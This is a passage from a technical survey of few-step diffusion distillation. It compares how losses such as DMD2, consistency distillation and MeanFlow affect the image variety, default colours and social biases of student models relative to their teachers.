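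Comparing groups added a further gain, plausibly because a score for single images cannot directly reward a mixture. Neither a picture of a male engineer nor one of a female engineer is better in itself. In the earlier example of 60% daylight and 40% night scenes, a single-image score would produce an even split only if it favoured night by exactly β × log(60/40), or about 0.04 at β = 0.1. The same score would make a base model that started with an even split produce more night scenes than daylight ones.

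## Do few-step models keep their teacher's variety?

Many few-step students produce a narrower range of images than their teachers, though their individual images are often better. Developers use preference training to change which images a model makes, but they use step distillation only to make it faster, so a four-step student should produce the same range of images as its 50-step teacher. How much variety a student loses depends largely on the training loss.

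A student can't simply take longer versions of the teacher's steps. *Posterior Matching Distillation* (Yesiltepe, Berner and colleagues, 2026) points out that one noisy image could have come from many different clean ones, and the teacher predicts only their average. Short steps towards that average work because the next prediction will be sharper, but a single long step produces a blurry image. The student therefore needs new training, for which there are three main kinds of loss.

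### Three families of loss

Consistency distillation trains the student to reach the end of the teacher's path in one jump. In the method that *Latent Consistency Models* (2023) introduced as LCM, the training program adds noise to a real image to get zₜ, and the teacher moves it a short way along its path to a cleaner version, zₛ. The student then predicts the end of the path from both points, and training reduces the gap between the two predictions:

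loss = ‖f(zₜ, t) − f̄(zₛ, s)‖²

Here f is the student and f̄ is a slowly updated copy of it, which this step leaves fixed. Near the end of the path, the correct output is almost the image itself. Training extends the student's predictions to earlier points on the path, one short stretch at a time, until it can predict that output from pure noise.

MeanFlow, from *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025), also reduces the number of steps, but it works with velocities. An ordinary flow model predicts how fast and in which direction the image is changing at one instant. MeanFlow predicts the average velocity over an interval, which is the total change divided by the time taken. If a pixel value falls from 10 to 4 over half a unit of time, its average velocity is −12, even if it fell unevenly. Multiplying −12 by 0.5 gives the whole change, −6, in one step.

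With both methods, every starting noise has its own target. If seed 17 leads the teacher to a daylight scene and seed 18 to a night scene, a student that turns both into daylight has a higher loss than one that matches the teacher. These students tend to fail by blurring instead, because one that can't tell the two seeds apart gets the lowest squared error by predicting the average of the two pictures. *CrossDistill* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of such methods as blurred or over-smoothed when there are only a few steps.

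Distribution matching, the approach behind DMD2, has no target for each seed. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis*, describe how it works:

1. The student turns random noise into a finished image.
2. The software adds fresh noise to that image.
3. Two networks estimate the score of the noisy image, which is the direction of change that would raise its log probability fastest. The frozen teacher estimates the score under its own distribution. A helper network, which keeps training on the student's latest images, estimates it under the student's.
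4. The software adjusts the student's weights so that the image moves in the direction of the teacher's score minus the student's score.

Each update makes the image more typical of the teacher's outputs and less typical of the student's. When the two distributions match, the scores cancel and the updates stop.

The original DMD also had a regression loss, which tied the student to the particular images its teacher made from particular noise. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), which introduced DMD2, dropped that loss and added an adversarial one. On a standard set of 64-pixel images, the one-step DMD2 student got a better FID than its teacher with the teacher's usual sampler.

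An adversarial loss trains the student to fool a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the student's images from real ones. In *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (ADD, 2023), the discriminator is a frozen image-recognition network with small trainable parts attached to several layers. The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) notes that the original ADD also uses score distillation, so the student gets some guidance from the teacher too. But *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) points out that an adversarial loss alone doesn't make a student follow the teacher's paths, so it doesn't ensure that the student covers everything the teacher can draw.

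### Why reverse KL tolerates missing images

DMD-style distribution matching minimizes reverse KL, KL(student ‖ teacher). The penalty in preference training uses the same direction, which does little to prevent a loss of variety. Forward KL, KL(teacher ‖ student), averages over the teacher's images instead of the student's.

Suppose a teacher makes three kinds of image for a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One student makes almost only the first kind, and another makes all three equally often.

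| Student | Probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.49, 0.02, 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Concentrated | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| Even | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

For the concentrated student, reverse KL is

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.49) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.49) = 0.68 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.63

The student hardly ever makes the third kind of image, so the term for it in reverse KL has a weight of only 0.01. In forward KL, the same term is 0.49 × ln(0.49/0.01) = 1.91, which is most of the total. Reverse KL is therefore slightly lower (better) for the concentrated student than for the even one, while forward KL is about five times as high.

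An exact copy of the teacher scores zero in both directions, so reverse KL doesn't inherently favor less variety. The direction matters when the student can't copy the teacher exactly, which is likely with so few steps. *CoDMD* (2026) analyzes an extreme case where the teacher's images fall into separate groups and the student can reproduce only one of them. Reverse KL is then −log π, where π is that group's share of the teacher's images. If the teacher draws 60% daylight and 40% night scenes, a daylight-only student scores 0.51 and a night-only student 0.92, so minimizing reverse KL favors the more common group.

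As in preference training, the student gets no direct signal from images it never makes (*Data-Forcing Distillation*, 2026). The images it does make don't help much either, because a score is the slope of a log probability, and multiplying the probability by a constant such as 0.6 doesn't change that slope. If daylight and night scenes don't overlap, the teacher's and student's scores for a daylight picture agree whether the student makes 60% daylight or 100%, so the update is zero. The noise added in step 2 makes the two groups overlap, which restores some of the signal.

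This argument makes narrowing plausible but doesn't show how much occurs in real models. Researchers usually call a loss "mode-seeking" if it favours the most common kinds of image and "mode-covering" if it favours keeping all kinds. According to *One-step Diffusion Models with f-Divergence Distribution Matching* (2025), most of these labels are based on observation rather than proof.

### Counting successes over many tries

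Benchmarks usually test one image per prompt, which can't reveal a loss of variety. In September 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, adapted a measure from tests of code-writing models. It is called pass@k, and it is the probability that at least one of k images satisfies the prompt. If q is the chance that a single image succeeds, then

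pass@k = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]

Suppose a test has two prompts. The teacher succeeds 30% of the time on each, while the student succeeds 80% of the time on one and never on the other.

| Images per prompt (k) | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The student does better than the teacher with one image, but the teacher does better with two. With eight, the teacher nearly always gets both prompts right, while the student still can't get the second one right.

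The researchers don't know q, so they generate n images, count the c successes, and calculate the share of possible groups of k images that contain at least one success. This share is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k). For tests with graded scores, they use best-of-k, the expected highest score among k images.

They first tried the measure on guidance, which is known to reduce variety. On one benchmark, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large did best with a guidance of 7 for a single image (k = 1). A guidance of 3.5 overtook 7 after a few images, and a guidance of 1 eventually did too.

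Pass@k measures whether a model can produce a valid image for a prompt at all, which is only part of its coverage. A model that drew the same correct picture for every seed of a given prompt would score perfectly at every k, despite having no variety within that prompt. Pass@k therefore needs to be paired with a direct measure of variety.

### Five students and their teachers

Wang, Wu and colleagues compared five few-step students with their slower counterparts on four benchmarks, generating 256 images per prompt. At k = 1, the student was ahead in all 20 comparisons, but the teacher overtook it at some larger k in 16 of them. The other four all involved LCM-SDXL, the only one of the five trained with a consistency loss alone.

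The table shows results on GenAI-Bench, which tests how well images follow varied instructions. An automatic judge marks each image as a success or failure. The right-hand columns count a prompt as solved only if at least two images succeed, which guards against a single lucky or misjudged image.

| Teacher and student | k at which the teacher overtakes | Teacher's lead at k = 256, in points | k, two successes needed | Lead, two successes needed |
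|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large and Turbo | 8 | 6.3 | 16 | 5.9 |
| Sana and Sana-Sprint | 8 | 6.3 | 16 | 6.3 |
| Qwen-Image and Lightning | 4 | 8.3 | 8 | 7.2 |
| Z-Image and Turbo | 8 | 10.8 | 16 | 10.1 |
| SDXL and LCM-SDXL | 256 | 0.4 | never | −0.9 |

SDXL never overtakes its student in the main comparison, which uses graded scores. In the third column it overtakes the student only at the very end, by 0.4 points.

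Even a judge that rarely makes mistakes could wrongly pass an image when it checks 256 of them for each prompt. To measure how often this happens, the researchers gave the judges images made for a different prompt. The GenAI-Bench judge passed none of 2,108 mismatched pairs, and the judge for another benchmark, GenEval2, passed 1 of 3,200. Errors that rare can't account for the gaps between teacher and student. On GenEval2, Z-Image left 1.1% of prompts unsolved after 256 images, and its Turbo student left 16.8%.

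Most of the students succeeded more reliably on the prompts they could solve but had more prompts that they never solved. They also lost variety on prompts that they solved every time. For three such prompts, the researchers made 100 images with SD3.5 Large and 100 with its Turbo student, and used CLIP to measure how far apart each model's images were. On average, the teacher's images were 2.5 to 3.4 times as far apart as the student's, even though the two models would have had identical pass@k scores on these prompts.

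LCM-SDXL fits the idea that consistency losses preserve variety, but it is only one model. Sana-Sprint also uses a consistency loss, combined with an adversarial one, and its teacher overtook it. Oddly, LCM-SDXL beat SDXL on the first image in every benchmark. When Yesiltepe and colleagues ran GenEval, SDXL scored 0.545 and LCM-LoRA, another version of the same method, scored 0.502. The results may differ because of the LCM release or the SDXL settings, so LCM's lead over its teacher may not hold generally.

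### Changing only the loss

The five pairs differ in design, training data and many other details as well as in their losses. To isolate the loss, Wang, Wu and colleagues distilled FLUX.1-dev into the same four-step design with three different losses, using the same collection of about a million images at 512 by 512 pixels. One was DMD2, which includes an adversarial term. Another was a version of ADD without any distribution matching, and the third was MeanFlow. They then made 128 images per GenEval2 prompt with each student and compared the results with a 50-step FLUX.1-dev. These were the best-of-k results after 4,500 training iterations:

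| Loss | Guidance | Student compared with its teacher, up to k = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | 1 | Ahead, but by less as k grows |
| DMD2 | 3.5 | Ahead at small k, then behind |
| DMD2 | 7 | Behind from k = 8, by over 11 points at k = 64 |
| ADD | 3.5 | Ahead up to k = 16, behind at 32 and 64 |
| MeanFlow | 3.5 | Ahead throughout |

The students also changed differently during training. DMD2's best-of-64 score rose at first and then fell, and its images for the same prompt became much more alike. MeanFlow's score kept rising while its variety stayed almost constant. ADD's variety also stayed steady, but well below the teacher's.

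This experiment is the best evidence that the choice of loss affects variety, since the students shared the same teacher, design and data. Reverse KL can't be the only cause of reduced variety, because ADD lost variety without a distribution-matching term. No student had distribution matching without an adversarial loss, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to DMD2's decline. MeanFlow kept its teacher's coverage on this benchmark, but it isn't an exact copy, since it scored higher than its teacher at every k.

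Yesiltepe and colleagues measured variety in several four-step versions of SDXL, using eight images for each of 1,632 prompts. They compared the images using DINOv2, an image-recognition network, and a higher score means more varied images. LCM-LoRA scored 0.339 and PCM, another consistency method, scored 0.320. Lightning, which combines an adversarial loss with a trajectory method, scored 0.305. DMD2 scored 0.252 and Turbo 0.247. One would expect this order from the losses, but without a score for SDXL itself, the results don't show how much variety each student lost.

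Video generators show a similar pattern. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested few-step versions of Wan, an open video model. Two students trained with distribution matching beat Wan when each model made one video per prompt, but soon fell behind as the number of videos, k, grew. The student trained with consistency distillation had lower visual quality than Wan at every k, but its best video tended to catch up with Wan's in matching the prompt.

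### The role of guidance

A student is usually trained on teacher predictions that include guidance. Wu and colleagues, for example, set the teacher's guidance at 3.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 8 for SDXL. Since guidance makes a teacher's images more alike, a student that matched the guided teacher perfectly would still produce less varied images than the teacher does without guidance.

*eDMD* (2026) cites an earlier study, D-DMD, which found that DMD works mainly because of the guidance in the teacher's predictions, and that distribution matching mostly keeps the training stable. If so, some of the loss of variety that researchers attribute to reverse KL comes from the target that the student learns to match.

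Guidance contributed to the loss of variety in the FLUX.1-dev experiment but doesn't fully explain it. Even at a guidance of 1, DMD2's best-of-64 score fell after its peak, and its images became more alike. Stronger guidance made this late decline worse. Guidance can't explain the difference between DMD2 and MeanFlow, because both students used a guidance of 3.5.

### The first step

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, asked where in the process the variety disappears. To test whether distillation damages the student's knowledge of concepts, they trained small adapters on SDXL and attached them, without retraining, to its Turbo, Lightning, LCM and DMD2 students. Some adapters were Concept Sliders, LoRAs that turn one attribute, such as age, up or down, and others taught the model a drawing style.

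Adapters trained on SDXL still worked on the students. A slider for age changed the CLIP score by 20.4% on SDXL, 17.8% on DMD2 and 27.1% on LCM. Across six adapters and four students, the effect was between 71% and 170% as large as on SDXL. Adapters trained on a student also worked on SDXL in the paper's examples, which exclude LCM because LoRAs were hard to train on it. The students seem to have kept much of SDXL's internal representation of these concepts, even though their images had become less varied. The scores don't measure whether an adapter has more side effects on a student than on SDXL.

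Gandikota and Bau then looked at what each model was heading towards at every step. Rearranging the noising formula gives an estimate of the finished picture from any noisy one:

x̂ = (zₜ − σₜε̂) / αₜ

Here ε̂ is the noise that the model predicts. In the students, this estimate already had the layout of the final image after one step, while SDXL took about 30% of its steps to reach that point. These shares are similar, since one step out of four is 25%, but SDXL's layout can change over about 15 predictions, while the student's is set in one.

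If the student loses variety in the first step, replacing only that step with the teacher's should restore it. Gandikota and Bau tested this by having SDXL take the first step and the DMD2 student take the other three. They made 100 images for each of five prompts and measured the average difference between them with DreamSim. SDXL scored 0.337, the student 0.264 and the hybrid 0.350. The student and the hybrid each took 0.64 seconds per image, while SDXL took 9.22 seconds.

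The hybrid worked best with almost no guidance in SDXL's step, so some of its variety may come from the low guidance rather than from the change of model. Skipping the student's first step also made the images more varied. This improved FID on real photographs from 15.52 for the full student to 10.12, slightly better than the hybrid's 10.79, but the images matched their prompts less well than the hybrid's.

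Liu, Li and colleagues also saw variety lost early in video generation. They compared partly finished videos made from different seeds at a noise level of about 0.94, where 1 is pure noise. The DMD student's videos were already similar, while the teacher's still differed. Their method, *CrossDistill*, trains the noisiest part of the path with a consistency loss and the rest with distribution matching. Swapping the two losses reduced both variety and quality, which supports the idea that the early steps matter most.

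### Repairing a finished student

In October 2026, Tang, Wang and colleagues repeated the replacement test on a four-step DMD student of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (*A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*). They replaced the student's first step with seven smaller teacher steps over the same range of noise. They measured variety as one minus the average similarity between ten images of the same prompt, using the network DINOv3 to compute similarity. Variety rose from 0.214 to 0.312, and it increased for 98 of 100 prompts. Replacing only the first step gave 91% of the gain they got from replacing more steps.

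They then built a cheap repair, called ReSeed, that doesn't need the teacher once training is over. It leaves all the student's weights unchanged and adds a fixed set of numbers, a bias, to the output of each block of the network. The bias is active only in the first step. Training adjusts it until the student's first step matches the teacher's average velocity over the same interval:

loss = average of ‖v_student − (z_end − z_start)/(t_end − t_start)‖²

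Here z_start is the random noise and z_end is where the teacher's small steps lead from it.

The bias is the same for every seed and prompt, so it contains no information about how one image should differ from another. It can still make images more varied because the network is nonlinear, so the same bias affects different inputs differently. A random bias hardly helped, giving a score of 0.219.

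| Teacher | Teacher's variety | Four-step student | Student with ReSeed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.294 | 37.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.283 | 0.236 | 0.328 | 39.3% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.242 | 0.158 | 0.234 | 48.3% |

For FLUX.1-dev, the repair adds 233,472 parameters, about 0.002% of the network's size, and is trained on 8,000 pairs of prompt and noise. It improved the student's FID from 40.2 to 34.7, but human preference scores fell slightly, as they did for the other two models. Users can adjust the strength of the bias. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, raising it from half to one and a half times the normal strength increased variety from 0.255 to 0.319 and improved FID, but the images matched their prompts less closely.

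More variety doesn't always mean a more faithful copy of the teacher. In the replacement test, the score of 0.312 was well above the teacher's 0.269, and ReSeed also made both Stable Diffusion students more varied than their teachers. Neither model was trained with the teacher starting an image and the student finishing it, so this hybrid may not produce the teacher's mix of images. If a teacher makes half its cars red and a repaired student makes cars in ten colours equally often, the student is more varied but has still drifted from the teacher. These experiments measure how much the images differ from one another. The next section covers whether their colours or people match the teacher's proportions.

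There is some evidence that ReSeed brings the student closer to its teacher at the first step, where it acts. Tang and colleagues took pairs of seeds and compared how far apart, and in what direction, the first step placed them in each model. The mismatch between student and teacher fell by a factor of 2.7 during training, and variety in the finished images rose as it fell. But the teacher's own behaviour depends on guidance, so a developer has to decide which guidance setting the student should match. Raising the teacher's guidance from 1 to 10 while training the bias lowered the repaired student's variety from 0.313 to 0.287.

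Other methods are designed to preserve variety during distillation. Wu and colleagues train the student's first step on the teacher's path and the later steps with the DMD loss, which they prevent from altering the first step. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, this raised variety on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to 0.282 but worsened FID from 37.4 to 43.3. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it improved both variety and FID.

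Yesiltepe and colleagues' method, Posterior Matching Distillation (PMD), goes further and trains the student to reproduce all the clean images that could lie behind a noisy one. The difficulty is that the teacher gives only their average. PMD gets round this by asking for a weighted average, in which each possible clean image x has the extra weight exp(λ · x) for some chosen direction λ. The probability of x given the noisy image z is proportional to

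p(x) × exp(−‖z − αx‖² / 2σ²)

Expanding the square gives a factor of exp(αz · x/σ²). Replacing z with z + (σ²/α)λ multiplies this by exp(λ · x), which is the extra weight. Evaluating the teacher once on a slightly shifted noisy image therefore gives the weighted average.

Suppose the clean value is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The plain average is 0, and a student that always outputs 0 matches it. With λ = 1, the teacher's weighted average is (e − 1/e)/(e + 1/e) = 0.76, but the student's is still 0, so the loss penalizes the error. Yesiltepe and colleagues prove that a student that matches the teacher for every λ in a small region around zero has the whole distribution right, provided the teacher's averages are exact. In practice, training estimates each average from only four student images and still needs an adversarial loss to make the pictures look realistic.

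With four steps on SDXL, PMD had a variety score of 0.518, about twice DMD2's 0.252. Their FIDs were almost the same, at 19.14 and 19.20, which again shows that FID is a poor measure of variety within a prompt. PMD was worse at drawing the requested objects, with a GenEval score of 0.554 against DMD2's 0.588. The variety comparison doesn't include SDXL itself, so PMD could have either matched its teacher's variety or exceeded it.

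### Students that copy their teacher seed by seed

The DMD loss doesn't link any particular noise to a particular image, so a student could swap the images it makes from two noises without changing the loss. But in June 2026, Li, Jones and colleagues reported in *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* that students often turn each noise into nearly the same image as the teacher does.

To measure this, they calculated the average squared distance between the teacher's and the student's images from the same noise. They compared it with the smallest average they could get by pairing the two sets of images in any other way:

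pairing inefficiency = (average for same-noise pairs / average for the best pairing) − 1

A value near 0 means the student kept the teacher's pairing. The value was 0.0367 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It was 8.55 on a toy problem whose data were points in a chessboard pattern, so that student had largely rearranged the pairs while still learning the right pattern.

The copying occurred without a regression or adversarial loss, and the teacher hadn't memorised its training images. The copying was stronger when the teacher had trained for longer. The inefficiency fell from 1.05 to 0.0367 as the MNIST teacher's training increased from 1,024 to 8,192 iterations. Li, Jones and colleagues suggest that, with complex data, a student can't rearrange the pairs much without distorting the distribution. In line with this, the student copied unusual digits more closely than typical ones.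 The researchers describe this evidence as mostly correlational, and they tested only small images, not large text-to-image models.

A student can copy its teacher's pairing and still produce a narrower range of images. Suppose that each image is a single number and that four seeds give −3, −1, 1 and 3 in the teacher and −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 in the student. The student's range is half as wide, but the seeds are in the same order and no other pairing brings the two sets closer together, so the pairing inefficiency is exactly 0. It would also be 0 if the student made the same image for all four seeds, because every pairing would then be equally good. A low inefficiency is therefore compatible with any amount of narrowing of this kind.

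## Do few-step models keep their teacher's defaults and social biases?

The prompt "a photo of a car" doesn't specify a colour. A model might draw 30% of its cars red, 30% grey and the rest in other colours. These proportions are one of the model's defaults. Few users would notice if a few-step student changed them, because each car would still look fine by itself.

Total variation measures the change as half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's shares. Suppose red cars rise from 30% of the teacher's cars to 50% of the student's, grey cars fall from 30% to 10%, and the other colours keep their shares. The total variation is (0.20 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.20, which means that one in five of the teacher's cars would need a new colour to match the student's mix.

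### Separating a shift from noise

Even two identical models show some distance by chance. If a colour's true share is p, the difference between its shares in two samples of n images has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n), and the average size of the difference is about 0.8 times that. For two identical models that draw 11 colours equally often, with 64 images in each sample, the average difference is about 0.04 per colour. The distance is half the sum of these differences, or about 0.22. Halving this noise requires four times as many images.

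In *DefaultShift* (August 2026), Yin and colleagues subtracted a noise floor of about 0.15 for every pair of models they tested. Subtraction alone still gives many false alarms, so they based firm claims on cross-fitting, the split-sample test described earlier.

If the student has, by chance, 6 percentage points more red than its teacher in the first half of the images, total variation counts the difference as 0.06 regardless of the second half. Cross-fitting keeps only the direction, "more red", and measures the change in the second half. If red is 4 points lower there, the change counts as −0.04. The software then swaps the halves and averages the two results. A real rise of 20 points would appear in both halves, so it would keep its size.

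In the simulations, both corrections underestimated real shifts by about 0.03 on average. Noise inflates an absolute difference mainly when the true difference is near zero. When the shift is large, noise lowers the measured value about as often as it raises it, so subtracting the whole noise floor removes too much. Cross-fitting slightly underestimates the shift whenever the first half gives the wrong direction.

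### Fourteen replacements

The team prompted each model for 48 everyday objects, from aeroplanes to umbrellas, using four plain phrasings such as "a photo of a car" and "a close-up photo of a car". They made 64 images per prompt, or 12,288 per model. A vision-language model then picked the object's colour from a list of 11 or answered "unclear".

| Slower model | Few-step model | Colour shift after subtracting noise | 95% interval | Cross-fitted shift |
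|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | NitroFusion, 4 steps | 0.303 | 0.252 to 0.354 | 0.271 |
| SDXL | Turbo | 0.254 | 0.215 to 0.293 | 0.228 |
| SDXL | DMD2 | 0.235 | 0.196 to 0.273 | 0.209 |
| SDXL | NitroFusion, 1 step | 0.228 | 0.184 to 0.273 | 0.203 |
| FLUX.1-dev | FLUX.1-schnell | 0.203 | 0.169 to 0.239 | 0.181 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SwD-FLUX | 0.187 | 0.150 to 0.225 | 0.166 |
| FLUX.1-dev | SenseFlow-FLUX | 0.182 | 0.143 to 0.222 | 0.161 |
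| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | TDM-SD3 | 0.170 | 0.136 to 0.205 | 0.150 |
| PixArt | PixArt-LCM | 0.120 | 0.092 to 0.148 | 0.104 |
| SDXL | Flash-SDXL | 0.114 | 0.088 to 0.141 | 0.098 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Hyper-SD15 | 0.079 | 0.061 to 0.098 | 0.066 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SD1.5-LCM | 0.066 | 0.050 to 0.083 | 0.055 |
| SDXL | Lightning | 0.060 | 0.044 to 0.077 | 0.049 |
| SDXL | LCM | 0.054 | 0.040 to 0.069 | 0.044 |

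The students at the bottom include all three LCM versions, which use a consistency loss. Among SDXL's students, LCM, Lightning, DMD2 and Turbo rank in the same order as they did for variety in the previous section, with the most varied student shifting least. But Lightning also has an adversarial loss and hardly shifted, so an adversarial loss doesn't always change a model's defaults much.

The size of a shift doesn't reveal its direction. Turbo and FLUX.1-schnell moved by similar amounts, but in opposite directions:

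| Few-step model | Change in grey, in points | Change in warm colours, in points |
|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | −12.4 | +15.9 |
| Turbo | −6.9 | +8.2 |
| LCM | −4.4 | +4.6 |
| Lightning | −3.8 | +4.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | +1.9 | −7.0 |

A student of FLUX.1-dev therefore won't necessarily turn warmer just because SDXL's students did. These averages also hide much of the change, because colors can shift differently for different objects. If a student draws more red apples and fewer red boats, the two changes may cancel out in the overall share of red, but total variation includes both because it is measured separately for each prompt.

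Colour changed more than the other attributes. In the six pairs the team examined most closely, the background shifted by 0.028 to 0.115 and the lighting by 0.022 to 0.090. In both cases, LCM or Lightning had the smallest shift and NitroFusion the largest. Viewpoint changed by at most 0.030, which is too little to support a general conclusion.

Colour shifts don't simply add up when one student model is distilled from another. NitroFusion was distilled from DMD2, which was distilled from SDXL. In a smaller test with 32 images per prompt, DMD2 was 0.249 from SDXL and the four-step NitroFusion was 0.163 from DMD2, but NitroFusion was only 0.269 from SDXL, much less than the sum of 0.412. The one-step NitroFusion was 0.170 from DMD2. In the main test, this version was no further from SDXL than DMD2 was, so the second round of distillation changed its colours without moving them further from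 SDXL's.

### Checking the labels against people

All these figures depend on a model that names colours, so Yin and colleagues checked it against people twice. In the first check, 15 annotators labelled 300 images from SDXL, Turbo and LCM, with three annotators per image. The model agreed with the majority on 91% of images that had a clear colour. In the second, people labelled 1,000 images from six pairs. Their labels gave shifts of 0.246 for NitroFusion, 0.208 for Turbo, 0.193 for DMD2 and 0.168 for FLUX.1-schnell, against 0.051 for LCM and 0.047 for Lightning. These shifts are a little lower than those from the model's labels, at least partly because this analysis used five broad colour groups and didn't count changes within a group.

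The large shifts are therefore well supported, but the small ones are less certain. With the human labels, the intervals for LCM and Lightning include zero. Labelling errors could also distort the measured shifts if they are more common on one model's images than the other's. In simulations, raising the error rate on the student's images by 10 percentage points created a false shift of 0.064, which is larger than LCM's measured shift. In the first human check, the labelling model was 2.6 percentage points less accurate on LCM's images than on SDXL's, with an interval that extends to 10.6 points. LCM might therefore have kept SDXL's colours almost exactly.

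### How much of the shift is lost variety?

Like CLIP score, other standard scores capture little of this colour shift. Changes in an aesthetic score, PickScore and two measures of visual variety each explained less than 5% of the variation in colour shift across objects. The variety measures compare whole images, so a difference in pose or background counts as much as a difference in colour.

Entropy, which measures the variety of the colours themselves, works much better. It is high when a model spreads its images evenly over the colours and low when it concentrates on a few. Across six model pairs, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the colour shift was 0.83. But entropy can't detect a swap between two colours' shares. If a teacher draws 10% of its cars red and 50% grey, and the student does the reverse, entropy stays the same although total variation is 0.40. In 67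 of 1,152 combinations of prompt and model pair, entropy hardly changed even though the raw distance was at least 0.30.

A further test of Turbo covered 100 objects and all four attributes. The average shift was 0.093, but only 0.026 in cases where Turbo kept its entropy. Most of Turbo's default shift, measured one attribute at a time, therefore seems to be loss of variety. The rest is a real change of preference, which restoring variety alone might not correct.

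Naming the colour in the prompt removed most of the difference. In five pairs, it reduced the colour shift by 73.8% to 89.7%, for example from 0.287 to 0.029 for DMD2 and from 0.284 to 0.065 for Turbo. This also serves as a control, since a labelling model that reported differences everywhere would have reported them here too. The simplest remedy for users is to specify any attribute that matters. Long prompts partly do this already, and the students with large shifts moved less on long, detailed prompts than on short ones (0.152 against 0.231).

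### Steps, guidance and weights

The shift doesn't seem to come mainly from the number of steps or the image size, which often change along with the weights. Turbo's shift was 0.313 with one step, 0.297 with two and 0.309 with four, so extra steps didn't bring it closer to SDXL. LCM's shift rose slightly, from 0.045 with two steps to 0.074 with eight. When the team compared models at the same image size, Turbo and DMD2 still had shifts of 0.270 and 0.250.

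Guidance matters more, at least for DMD2. The team raised SDXL's guidance, recorded how each colour's share changed, and compared those changes with each student's shift. They used cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern and 0 means no relation. DMD2 scored 0.923, LCM 0.670 and Lightning 0.575. DMD2's colours looked like those SDXL would produce at a guidance of about 15, three times the setting in the main comparison. This fits the finding that DMD students learn largely from guided predictions.

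Turbo scored only 0.269, so its shift needs another explanation. The shift was largest for objects that SDXL draws in many colours, and the share of the most common colour rose by 19 points on average. Changing SDXL's guidance doesn't bring the two models together either. The distance between them stayed within 0.285 to 0.325 as the team varied SDXL's guidance from 3 to 9. The team acknowledges that all this evidence is correlational. They didn't retrain a student with a different guidance setting to see whether its colours changed.

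Gandikota and Bau's hybrid, in which the teacher takes the first step, restored SDXL's level of variety but only partly restored its colours. The colour shift fell from 0.201 to 0.141 for DMD2 and from 0.297 to 0.160 for Turbo. A hybrid can therefore be as varied as its teacher and still have different defaults.

### Choosing images to match the teacher

Yin and colleagues also tried to correct the defaults without changing the student. Their method, DefaultShift-Select, has three stages:

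1. The slower model makes 32 images of an object, and the labelling model counts their colours.
2. The student makes 128 images of the same object, and the software removes those that fit the prompt poorly.
3. The software picks 32 of the remaining images, one at a time, so that their colours match the slower model's as closely as possible.

According to human labels, this reduced the shift by 10.3% for Turbo, 11.7% for DMD2 and 35.1% for FLUX.1-schnell, with no measurable loss of quality. The reductions for Turbo and DMD2 are small because selection can't supply colours that the student rarely draws. By the labelling model's count, even the best possible choice from the same images would have reduced their shifts by only about a fifth.

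The method also takes longer than the reported speed-up suggests. Making and sorting four times as many images takes 65% as long as using the slower model, which the paper presents as a 1.53-fold speed-up. That figure can't include the 32 images the slower model makes at the start, since making those alone takes as long as the job the method is meant to replace. The method saves time only if one set of colour counts is used for many batches of images.

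Matching the colours can matter when the images are used as training data. The team trained classifiers to recognise ten kinds of object from generated images, then tested them on images split equally among six colours. Accuracy was 78.4% with images from the slower models and 72.1% with images from the students. On each classifier's worst colour, accuracy was 70.1% and 59.8%, respectively. Training on the selected student images raised the students' figures to 76.4% overall and 67.3% on the worst colour. On a test set with colours in their natural proportions, the measured gain was only 1.1 points, and the true gain could be zero.

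### Gender, race and age

When a prompt asks for "a nurse" or "an engineer" without specifying gender or race, the model's choices of these are defaults too. In Yin and colleagues' occupation test, described earlier, Turbo showed a stronger gender bias than SDXL, while the LCM version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed a slightly weaker one than the original. Lightning, with a score of 0.001, and the LCM version of SDXL showed no clear change.

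The mix of skin tones shifted by 0.111 in Turbo, 0.038 in LCM and 0.016 in Lightning. Turbo's shift is the clearest. LCM's interval, 0.008 to 0.069, excludes zero, but it is weak evidence because it comes from the floor-subtraction method, which has a high false alarm rate. The shifts are unsigned, so they don't show whether skin tones became lighter or darker.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasIG*, reached what looks like a different conclusion. On their main scale, where 100 means least biased, SDXL scored 89.3, Turbo 87.8, LCM 86.9 and Lightning 85.8. They call this bias amplification through distillation. The same scores appear in an earlier paper by Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BIGbench*, so the two papers are one piece of evidence. The earlier one also breaks the scores down. For occupations, they are:

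| Model | Sex | Race | Age | Published total | Recalculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 95.9 | 84.7 | 86.1 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Lightning | 96.4 | 80.4 | 81.0 | 86.9 | 86.9 |
| Turbo | 95.5 | 83.0 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| LCM | 96.2 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 86.1 | 89.1 |

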